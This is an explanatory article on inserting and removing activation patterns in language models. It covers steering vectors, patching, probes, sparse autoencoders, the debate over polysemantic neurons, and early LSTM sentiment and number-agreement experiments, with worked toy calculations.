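# Inserting and Removing Activation Patterns in Language Models to Change What They Generate

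## What does it mean to insert or remove an activation pattern?

Activation intervention means changing the numbers a neural network computes while it runs and comparing its output with what it would otherwise have produced. A language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one small piece after another. Its numbers often form similar patterns when the text concerns the same thing, such as cheese or refusing a request. Researchers look for such a pattern, insert it while the model processes unrelated text or remove it while the model processes related text, and check whether the wording of the output changes as they predicted.

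Some researchers insert or remove activation patterns to find out which internal computations produce a given behaviour, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Others want to control the model, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the method's advantages: it usually needs less data than retraining, takes little compute to run and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The basic idea is older than language models. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) recount that early neural-network researchers disabled units at random and saw performance decline gradually instead of collapsing.

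### From text to scores

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets non-specialists run interventions. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer transforms them using weights, also called parameters, which training has already fixed. The numbers produced along the way are the activations, which, unlike the weights, change with the input.

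A hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer and one token. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is a single number, but researchers differ on which units they call neurons. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) treats every entry of a hidden state as a neuron, which gives 4,096 neurons at each of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word only for units inside one particular component of a layer. Below, an activation pattern means any recurring configuration of activations that goes with a concept. It can be one neuron, a group of neurons at set values, or a direction in the space of possible hidden states.

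At the end the network computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and each is a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state, sometimes with a constant added. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. For token i with logit zᵢ,

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit does not change them. The program running the model then picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A word introduced by an intervention therefore keeps influencing later words even after the experimenter stops intervening.

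### Two kinds of network

A recurrent network handles a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. At step t it computes a new hidden state from the current input x(t) and the previous hidden state:

h(t) = W·[x(t), h(t−1)] + b

The square brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, W is a matrix of weights, and b is a vector of constants. Wu and colleagues used a small network of this form for letter sequences. It has 12 hidden units that all start at zero, and a second matrix turns the current input and the new hidden state into logits. Earlier letters can affect the next prediction only through h(t−1), so overwriting that vector replaces the network's entire memory.

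A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no such bottleneck. It keeps a running vector for every token, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account that most later work follows. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token on its own. With x for the residual stream as it enters a layer, and leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, the layer computes

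x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it out.

In attention, a token can receive information from itself and earlier tokens but not from later ones, which limits how far an edit can spread. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream at the fifth token, halfway up the network. The change passes to the higher layers at that token and, through attention, to the higher layers at later tokens. The activations at the first four tokens don't change. Later tokens can still draw on those four, so the edit may have little effect if the information it targets is also present there.

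The additive design also explains why people intervene most often in the residual stream. An inserted vector reaches the higher layers in the same form as any layer's ordinary output. *MetaSteer* (2026) calls the residual stream the most common site for run-time edits, but notes that a change there can affect many later computations at once, which makes it harder to alter only one thing.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the individual entries of the residual stream have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match and get a model with identical behaviour. So there is no particular reason to expect "cheese" to occupy entry number 1,207. A direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions among all the entries, is a more natural candidate. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes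 the simplest version of this view, in which every concept has its own vector and a hidden state is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Inserting a concept would then mean adding its vector, and removing it would mean subtracting that vector. But McCoy and colleagues also explain that sums ignore order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, and a model that tells them apart must hold more than a sum.

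### The operations

Four operations cover nearly all the experiments. In each, h is the hidden state before the change.

Overwriting replaces h with a chosen vector p:

h becomes p

Replacing h with p erases whatever h contained. Experimenters often overwrite only a chosen group of neurons. Wu and colleagues call this grafting when p holds those neurons' average values for a concept.

Addition keeps h and shifts it:

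h becomes h + a·v

Here v is the steering vector and a is the strength, the number that multiplies v. A negative strength subtracts the vector. Experimenters find v in several ways. The simplest is to take the average hidden state on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it.

Zeroing sets chosen neurons to 0 and leaves the others untouched:

hᵢ becomes 0 for every neuron i in the chosen group

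Wu and colleagues call this freezing. A common variant puts in each neuron's average over many inputs instead of 0.

Projection removes a direction. When v has length 1, the dot product h·v (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) measures how far h extends along v. Taking away exactly that much gives

h becomes h − (h·v)v

After this step, the dot product of the hidden state with v is 0, whatever it was before. Subtracting a fixed vector instead takes the same amount from every input, including inputs that had little of the pattern.

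Setting the value along a direction to 0 can push activations to one side instead of removing the concept. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) examined a direction linked to how often a model calls an outside tool. In both models that it tested this way, the average value along the direction was negative, so setting the value to 0 put it 2.1 standard deviations above the average in Qwen3-4B and 1.3 above in Gemma-4-E4B. The same paper compares addition with clamping, which sets the value along v to a chosen number c for every input by changing h to h + (c − h·v)v. Projection is clamping with c = 0. Clamping erases the differences between inputs along that direction, while addition preserves them.

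### A worked example

Suppose a model has a hidden state with two entries, h = (2, 1), and a vocabulary of two tokens, "cheese" and "bread". The logit for "cheese" uses the weights (1, 1), so it is 2 + 1 = 3. The logit for "bread" uses the weights (1, −1) and then adds 3, so it is 2 − 1 + 3 = 4. Softmax gives "cheese" a probability of e³ / (e³ + e⁴) = 20.1 / 74.7, or about 27%.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, is the direction associated with cheese. Adding it at strength 3 gives (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4). To project it out instead, we compute h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 and subtract 2v from h, which gives (0.8, −0.6). The table shows these results and three other changes to the same hidden state.

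| Change | New hidden state | "cheese" logit | "bread" logit | Chance of "cheese" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| Add 3v | (3.8, 3.4) | 7.2 | 3.4 | 98% |
| Project v out | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 | 4.4 | 1.5% |
| Overwrite with p = (1, 3) | (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Zero the second neuron | (2, 0) | 2 | 5 | 5% |
| Zero the first neuron | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 27% |

Equal increases in strength change the probability by unequal amounts. Adding v once raises the probability of "cheese" from 27% to 65%, adding it twice raises it to 90%, and adding it three times raises it to 98%. The logits move by the same amount each time, but softmax flattens out near 0% and 100%. An experiment that records only the most likely word would show a single jump at a strength of 0.625, where the two words are equally likely.

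In a real model, there are usually many more layers between the edit and the logits. Their computations are not simple weighted sums, and the normalisation step rescales whatever the edit produced, so nobody can work out the result without running the model.

### Patching and steering

Researchers use these operations in two ways. One is patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, usually to locate a piece of information in the model. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter records the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt and replaces the hidden state at one layer and one token with the recorded one. If the answer changes to "Paris", that hidden state contained enough information to change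 the answer in this context. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. A full study repeats this over many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

Steering adds a vector during generation to push the output towards a concept or behaviour, and normally applies the same vector to many different prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that patching and steering can use the same mechanics but differ in purpose, since patching is used for diagnosis and steering for control. A patched hidden state is one the model produced on some real input, although its new surroundings may be unusual, whereas adding a large vector may create a hidden state that no ordinary input would produce. Such off-distribution activations can change the output for reasons unrelated to the concept.

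### Why reading activations is not enough

Observing activations is much easier than intervening on them. The standard tool for observing them is a probe, a small, separate classifier trained to predict from the activations whether a concept is present. Probes often succeed, but this does not show that the model uses the information they find, because a probe can pick up traces that play no part in producing the output. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word.

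The cheese example contains such a trace. Both tokens give the first neuron a weight of 1, so it raises both logits equally and has no effect on their probabilities. Suppose this neuron were high in every passage about dairy products. A probe could then use it to detect the topic perfectly, yet setting it to zero or to a thousand would leave "cheese" at 27%. Changing the neuron would reveal that it has no effect on the output, but further observation would not, because the correlation is real.

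This reasoning follows the account of causation that Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher James Woodward, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed. They also report a stricter standard for saying that a pattern *represents* something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, it must affect behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it must be able to be wrong, as when the cheese pattern appears and there is no cheese. Probing tests only whether the pattern carries the information, so interventions are needed to test whether it affects behaviour.

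Lincroft and colleagues used both methods on the same hidden state, taken at the word "Tower" in layer 20. They applied the model's final scoring step to it early, an observational technique called the logit lens, and "France" ranked first and "Paris" only third. Copying that hidden state into the Colosseum run changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so the ranking alone would have been a poor guide to what the hidden state could do.

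Interventions also have a limitation, because different vectors can produce the same output. In the toy example, the vector w = (−0.6, 0.8) points the opposite way from v along the first neuron, yet adding 3w gives (0.2, 3.4), and "cheese" again comes out at 98%. Success with v therefore shows that something in v affects the choice of word, but not that the model itself relies on v rather than w or one of many other vectors. For this reason, Millière and Buckner ask that the output change in the way the hypothesis predicts, and that merely disturbing the network could not explain the change.

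An experimenter who inserts or removes a pattern has to test whether the output changes as predicted, and how often it does so across many inputs, not just the ones that make good examples. They also have to test whether the effect holds for other tasks and languages, larger models and different architectures.

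## How is the pattern for a concept found?

The methods differ mainly in how much labelled text they need. Some require a researcher to mark every place where a concept occurs. Others sort unlabelled hidden states into groups, and the researcher then works out what, if anything, each group stands for.

### Averaging over a word's occurrences

Population averaging, a method that Wu and colleagues developed, needs a text in which the researcher knows where the concept occurs. For a word such as "cheese", they record the hidden state at the word's last token, which lets them combine occurrences that the model has split into tokens differently. If V is the set of positions where the word ends, and |V| is their number, the mean hidden state is

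m = (1/|V|) Σ hⱼ, summed over every position j in V

They then keep only the neurons that stay close to this mean:

C = all neurons i for which |hᵢⱼ − mᵢ| ≤ tol at every position j in V

Here hᵢⱼ is the value of neuron i at position j, and tol is a tolerance. The condition has to hold at every occurrence, so one odd sentence can exclude a neuron. The pattern for "cheese" is the group C and the mean value of each neuron in it. Grafting copies those means into another hidden state.

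To check whether the pattern really marks the word, Wu and colleagues turn it into a detector. The distance of a hidden state h from the pattern is

D(h) = (1/d) Σ (hᵢ − mᵢ)², summed over the neurons in C

where d is the number of neurons in the whole layer. The threshold Δ is the largest distance among the occurrences in the training text, and any new hidden state with D(h) ≤ Δ counts as a detection. The true positive rate is the share of real occurrences that the detector finds, and the false positive rate is the share of other positions where it gives a false alarm. Wu and colleagues try 40 tolerances, starting at 2 and shrinking by a fifth each time. They keep the one that gives the best combination of the two rates on the training text, then measure both rates on new text.

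A layer with three neurons is enough to see what the rule selects. Suppose "cheese" occurs three times:

| Hidden state | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "cheese" | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Second "cheese" | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Third "cheese" | 0.8 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean for "cheese" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Largest deviation from that mean | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Mean for other words | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

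With a tolerance of 0.3, the rule keeps neurons 1 and 3. The second occurrence lies furthest from the pattern, so Δ = (0.2² + 0.1²)/3, or about 0.017. A new hidden state (1.1, 5.0, 2.9) has a distance of about 0.007, which is below Δ, so it counts as "cheese" whatever the value of neuron 2. The average of the other words has a distance of 3, far above Δ, so it doesn't count.

The rule selects neuron 1 even though its average is the same for other words. It selects steady neurons whether or not they are distinctive, so it would always select one that has the same value for every input. The false positive rate doesn't reveal such neurons because it measures the group as a whole, and here neuron 3 alone prevents the false alarms.

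In LLaMA-3-8B, the detectors for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" had high true positive rates and low false positive rates at every layer. This result is trivial at the first layer, where the model has only looked up each token in a fixed table. Wu and colleagues then tested the 100 most frequent English words and added T5, RWKV and Mamba, three much smaller models with different designs. The method did better on words with specific meanings than on prepositions. They suggest that a network may have many patterns for one preposition, depending on the context, and that averaging mixes them together.

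They also shifted the recorded positions by up to two tokens in either direction to look for patterns that precede a word or persist after it. The pattern at "cheese" differs from the one that follows it and the one that predicts it, and the predictive pattern involves fewer neurons. An experimenter who wants to insert "cheese" therefore has to choose between the pattern for having just read the word and the pattern for being about to produce it.

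Wu and colleagues applied the same method to a story structure in which someone visits a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. They extracted a pattern from 20 stories with this structure, using 13 other stories as controls. The pattern appeared at the ends of sentences in 18 new stories of the same kind but not in 15 new controls. However, 33 test stories is a small number for a pattern chosen from thousands of neurons.

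### Contrasting texts with and without the concept

The difference of means removes whatever the two sets of texts share:

v = (mean hidden state with the concept) − (mean hidden state without it)

For the three neurons above, v = (1.0, 0.4, 3.0) − (1.0, 0.4, 0.0) = (0, 0, 3.0), so only neuron 3 remains. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* introduces directions with a simpler method, in which a researcher averages the activations on texts about cats and takes the line from zero to that average. Without the subtraction, the average also contains everything that texts about cats have in common with other texts.

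The contrasting examples partly determine what v represents. If the "cheese" texts are recipes and the others are news reports, v will represent cooking as well as cheese. Pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept reduce this problem, though they take more work to write.

The difference of means also ignores differences in spread. Suppose neuron 1 was either −3 or 5 for other words, equally often. Its average would still be 1.0, so the method would still discard it. But a value close to 1.0 would now be good evidence of "cheese", which population averaging would use.

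A linear classifier, the kind of probe that researchers use most, learns from the same labelled examples. Logistic regression, for instance, computes

P(concept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The vector w then serves as the direction. Its length says little about how far the concept normally moves the activations: when the two classes are perfectly separable, training can improve the fit indefinitely just by making w longer. The experimenter therefore has to choose the strength separately. Recursive feature machines also learn directions from labels, but can use relationships that are not linear.

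### Training a direction to produce the output

Experimenters can also skip the labels on hidden states and supply examples of the text they want. They start with some vector v, add it to the hidden state while the model processes a prompt, and measure

L(v) = −Σ log P(desired text, given the prompt and the added vector v)

Gradient descent changes v a little at a time in whichever direction reduces L fastest, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

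The earlier toy model, with its two neurons and its choice between "cheese" and "bread", shows what this finds. At the hidden state (2, 1) the logit is 2 + 1 = 3 for "cheese" and 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 for "bread", which has a constant of 3 added to its weighted sum, so the probability of "cheese" is 27%. The constant doesn't change with the hidden state, so the gradient of the log-probability of "cheese" is (1 − 0.27) times the difference between the two tokens' weights, or

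0.73 × [(1, 1) − (1, −1)] = (0, 1.46)

If v starts at zero, training moves it only along the second neuron, even if every real passage about cheese raises the first. The resulting direction produces the word effectively because training optimized it for that, but it may not resemble anything the model computes when processing text about cheese. In a model with thousands of neurons per layer, the vector that training finds can also depend on its starting value.

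### Finding patterns without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a small number of active parts. In its simplest form it computes

fₖ = max(0, eₖ·h + bₖ)

ĥ = c + Σₖ fₖdₖ

The number fₖ is the activation of feature k, and dₖ is that feature's direction. There are usually many more features than entries in h. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ

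The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes having many features active at once. Without a limit on the length of the dₖ, training could reduce the second term by making the activations small and the directions long. Features are named only after training, when somebody inspects the texts that activate them. To insert a concept, an experimenter adds a multiple of its dₖ to the hidden state. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) extracted such features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which first appeared online in 2024.

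The names researchers give to features can be wrong. Astral Codex Ten recounts that researchers who looked more closely at a feature they had taken to mean "God" could find it active on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to God. Different teams also got different features from the same model. Sparse autoencoders can do well on the usual summary measures even when the network they analyse has random weights, so a tidy-looking feature is not enough to show that the model learned the concept.

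Wu and colleagues have two label-free methods. The first, discrete sequence chunking, is for small networks. It sorts each neuron's values into a few clusters and writes the cluster numbers side by side, so the hidden state of their 12-neuron recurrent network becomes a string of 12 digits. In one trained network, the string 221103343111 corresponded to the letter A and 213211131132 to B, while the filler letter E had many strings. A lookup table from strings to letters identified the current input perfectly on test sequences. The method then repeatedly merges strings that often occur next to each other, much as some tokenizers build words out of letters, to find patterns that extend over several steps. It doesn't suit large models because clustering thousands of neurons one by one takes a lot of computation, and with 4,096 digits hardly any string would occur twice.

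For large models they learn a dictionary of K vectors instead. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of length:

sim(D, x) = D·x / (‖D‖ ‖x‖)

Given M hidden states x₁ to x_M, training maximises the average similarity between each hidden state and its best match in the dictionary:

L = −(1/M) Σₘ maxₖ sim(Dₖ, xₘ)

Wu and colleagues' method assigns each hidden state to one dictionary entry, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes it as a sum of several features. They trained a dictionary of 2,000 entries for each layer of LLaMA-3 while the model read Jane Austen's *Emma*. Some entries corresponded closely to parts of speech, such as possessive nouns. But at layer 10, the typical cosine similarity between a hidden state and its best match was only around 0.5. Squaring this gives the share of the hidden state's squared length that lies along the entry, which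 is about 0.25, so the entry leaves out about three-quarters.

Suppose an experimenter wants to insert "cheese" into the hidden state (−0.5, 0.7, 0.2), which the model computed for some other word. If one dictionary entry matched all three occurrences in the earlier table, and nothing else, it would settle at about (0.31, 0.10, 0.94). The methods would then make these changes:

| Method | Change | New hidden state |
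|---|---|---|
| Population averaging | Set neuron 1 to 1.0 and neuron 3 to 3.0 | (1.0, 0.7, 3.0) |
| Difference of means, strength 1 | Add (0, 0, 3.0) | (−0.5, 0.7, 3.2) |
| Dictionary entry, strength 3 | Add (0.9, 0.3, 2.8) | (0.4, 1.0, 3.0) |

All three bring neuron 3 to about the same level, but their effects on neuron 1 differ. Population averaging erases its value of −0.5, which may have carried information about the original word. A linear classifier would probably put most of its weight on neuron 3, the only neuron whose average changes. A sparse autoencoder could reach the same direction by storing (1.0, 0.4, 0.0) in its constant c. These numbers aren't enough to calculate the vector that gradient descent would find, because that vector depends on what the later layers do with each neuron.

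### Why a good detector may be a poor lever

Wu and colleagues compared population averaging with sparse autoencoder features as detectors of their three example words. They used an existing autoencoder for LLaMA-3, took the features that responded most to each word, and set the thresholds on training text, as they had for their own patterns. Population averaging was better overall, but the comparison favoured it because it used labels to choose its neurons and could combine many of them, while each autoencoder feature is a single direction learned from unlabelled text. A linear classifier trained on the same labels would be a closer comparison.

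A pattern that detects a concept perfectly may still have little effect, or the wrong effect, when inserted. Suppose neuron A rises by 3 when the text is about cheese but also varies with sentence length, while neuron B varies only with sentence length, by the same amount. Then A − B is 3 for texts about cheese and 0 for others, so a classifier with weights (1, −1) never makes a mistake. The concept changes only A, and the difference of means is (3, 0). Adding the classifier's weights to the activations raises A but also lowers B, which disturbs the model's information about sentence length.

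A detector may also rely on neurons that later layers don't use, like the dairy neuron in the earlier example. Or attention may have already copied the information to other tokens, in which case a later edit at the original token doesn't change those copies.

Some researchers search directly for features or neurons that change a model's output. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, used gradients to find features whose change would affect the output. The *Neuron Persona Library* used a cruder method. It raised and then lowered the activation of each of a model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Changing a single neuron can evidently change an answer, but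 the experiment doesn't show what those neurons respond to in ordinary text.

### Neurons, groups or directions

Researchers disagree about whether a concept is represented by a single neuron, a group of neurons or a direction. Early work on image models found polysemantic neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. The best-known one, in Google's 2014 image model InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

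The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the readings for the three concepts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a cut-off at 0 identifies it correctly. When the first two are both present, interference lowers both of their readings to 0.5. Superposition works well when concepts are rare and seldom occur together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a range from dedicated neurons for the most common and important concepts to more superposition for rarer ones. Its examples include one neuron that responded to French text and another that responded to six unrelated phrases.

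On this account, editing single neurons is imprecise. In the three-concept example, setting the first neuron to zero removes the first concept, but it also cuts the readings of the second and third from 1 to 0.75 when they are present. Editing along a concept's direction avoids some of that damage. Gorton (2024) provided evidence for such directions in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* by training sparse autoencoders on that model's early layers. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that were not apparent in any single neuron, and separated some mixed neurons into simpler features. But a neuron can also look mixed without any crowding. If two concepts have the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), each neuron responds to both, but the concepts don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular.

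On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he rejects much of this account. He had helped to establish it. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he co-wrote the 2020 paper on circuits in vision models and later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length on his blog, thezvi. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counts each side of a neuron's range, above or below zero, as a separate "neuron pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2–4%. The share with one main job would be lower for whole neurons. If it were 90% for poles and the two sides were independent,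 both sides would have one main job in only 81% of neurons.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

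A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already suggested that a unit that seems to respond to unrelated things may track a single concept that people don't recognise, such as the entropy of a physical system. But it is hard to say what counts as one concept, because with enough ingenuity people can find a common description for almost any list of texts. *NeuronScope* (January 2026) instead sorts the texts that strongly activate a neuron into groups and explains each group separately. These groups could be unrelated concepts or variants of one concept, and the same examples may fit both descriptions. A fairer test is whether a description written from some examples predicts the neuron's response to new ones, including near misses like the dobermann.

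Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar objection. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. In Hindustan Times he adds that making sense of part of what a neuron does is much easier than guaranteeing a complete explanation. Mowshowitz calls the essay good work that people have overstated, and warns that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons interpreted rests on figures that are not comparable. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL in 2023. On that model Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as "one main meaning". The essay had no technical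 companion paper when it appeared, and Cammarata calls its thesis a working hypothesis.

The disagreement is partly about which numbers count as neurons. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons are units inside its feed-forward blocks. The network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which gives individual units a special status. Wu and colleagues use "neurons" for entries of the hidden state, which have no such status in the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues' rotation argument shows. Cammarata could therefore be right about feed-forward neurons even if directions are the better unit for the residual stream. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects something similar. He predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will prove best and that features with several dimensions will suit the residual stream, and he considers the feed-forward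 blocks already fairly tractable.

Each feed-forward neuron has a fixed output vector uᵢ, and the block adds Σ aᵢuᵢ to the residual stream, where aᵢ is the neuron's activation. Raising one neuron's activation by 5 therefore has the same effect as adding the steering vector uᵢ at strength 5. If Cammarata's claim is right, each neuron with a clear job would provide a candidate steering vector without further training. Many would be very narrow, such as his example of a neuron for the feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. He expects a broad concept such as deception to consist of smaller parts, so inserting it might still require a group of neurons.

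## What happens when a recurrent network's hidden state is changed?

Researchers were already changing the hidden states of recurrent networks before transformers replaced most of these networks in language processing. A recurrent network carries information about earlier text forward only in its hidden state, so an experimenter can change that state once and see how long the effect lasts, or hold part of it at a chosen value while the network generates text.

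The early experiments used long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. Each unit of an LSTM has a memory cell C and passes a value h to the rest of the network:

C(t) = f(t)·C(t−1) + i(t)·C̃(t)

h(t) = o(t)·tanh(C(t))

Here C̃(t) is a new value the unit could store, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1, and the network recomputes them at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f sets how much of the old content stays in the cell. The input gate i sets how much of the new value enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives.

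### One unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) and had no sentiment labels. They then trained a logistic regression to classify reviews as positive or negative from the network's memory cells, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them contained almost all the information about sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

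Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. One review generated at 1 began "Best hammock ever!", and one generated at −1 included "A waste of time and money." The negative setting was less consistent. Every negative sample contained some negative sentences, but a few also contained praise. One opened with "Great little item" before complaining about how hard it was to attach to a crib. They suggest this may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

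They printed only five samples for each setting and gave no success rate, so the experiment demonstrates the effect without measuring how reliably it occurs. The two settings, 1 and −1, are also extreme. By the equation for h, a unit can approach these values but never reach them, so no real review would produce them, let alone keep them constant. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a blog post about the same work, reports that the unit's value normally shifts sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and often again at the end of a sentence. Overwriting the value at every step prevents these shifts, so the samples can't show how long a single change would have lasted.

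A single unit of the LSTM carries sentiment, whereas individual entries of a transformer's residual stream have no special status. An LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, so rotating the memory would change what the network computes. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may encourage the network to store a concept in one unit instead of spreading it over many.

### Changing the number of a subject

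Changing a recurrent network's hidden state at one word can affect which word it chooses several steps later. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) showed this for subject-verb agreement in *Under the Hood*. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy" even though "cars" is closer. They used an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each, which another team had trained on Wikipedia. They counted the model as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

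Giulianelli and colleagues first trained classifiers to predict from the hidden values and memory cells whether the verb should be singular or plural. In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the classifiers already did worse at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. So they intervened there. They stopped the LSTM after the subject, compared each classifier's prediction with the right answer, and moved the activations h a small distance in the direction that reduced the error E:

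h becomes h − 0.5·(∂E/∂h)

Then they let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence without further changes.

If the classifier is a logistic regression with weights w, and p is its predicted probability of a plural verb, the usual error measure turns this into

h becomes h + 0.5·(y − p)·w

where y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. This is the addition of a steering vector w whose strength depends on the sentence. If the classifier is confidently wrong, the change is large, and if it is already right, there is almost none.

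Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the words with random ones of the same type. The test set has only 41 natural sentences, so the first gain is just three more correct answers (35 instead of 32). The second gain is 18 more correct answers out of 369 (279 instead of 261). This is better evidence, but the nonsense sentences are not independent, because each natural sentence supplied nine of them.

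One example is "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". If we read the scores as natural logarithms of probabilities, "suggests" was 0.95 times as likely as "suggest" before the intervention and 2.1 times as likely after it, mostly because "suggest" became less likely. The scores for "in" and "2003" barely changed, so the intervention had not simply disrupted the LSTM's predictions.

The intervention uses the right answer for each sentence, so it can't improve a network on sentences without a supplied answer. Even with these answers, accuracy stayed well below 100%. A larger step might have helped, or the LSTM may also use number information that the classifiers' directions don't capture.

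### Removing single units

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the units that store this information in the same Wikipedia-trained LSTM. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and tested the network on sentences built from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Two units stood out because zeroing unit 988 harmed agreement with singular subjects and zeroing unit 776 harmed agreement with plural ones.

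| Example | Zeroed unit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 988 | 98.7% | 82.0% |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 776 | 99.3% | 79.2% |
| The boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 988 | 91.2% | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 776 | 99.2% | 63.7% |

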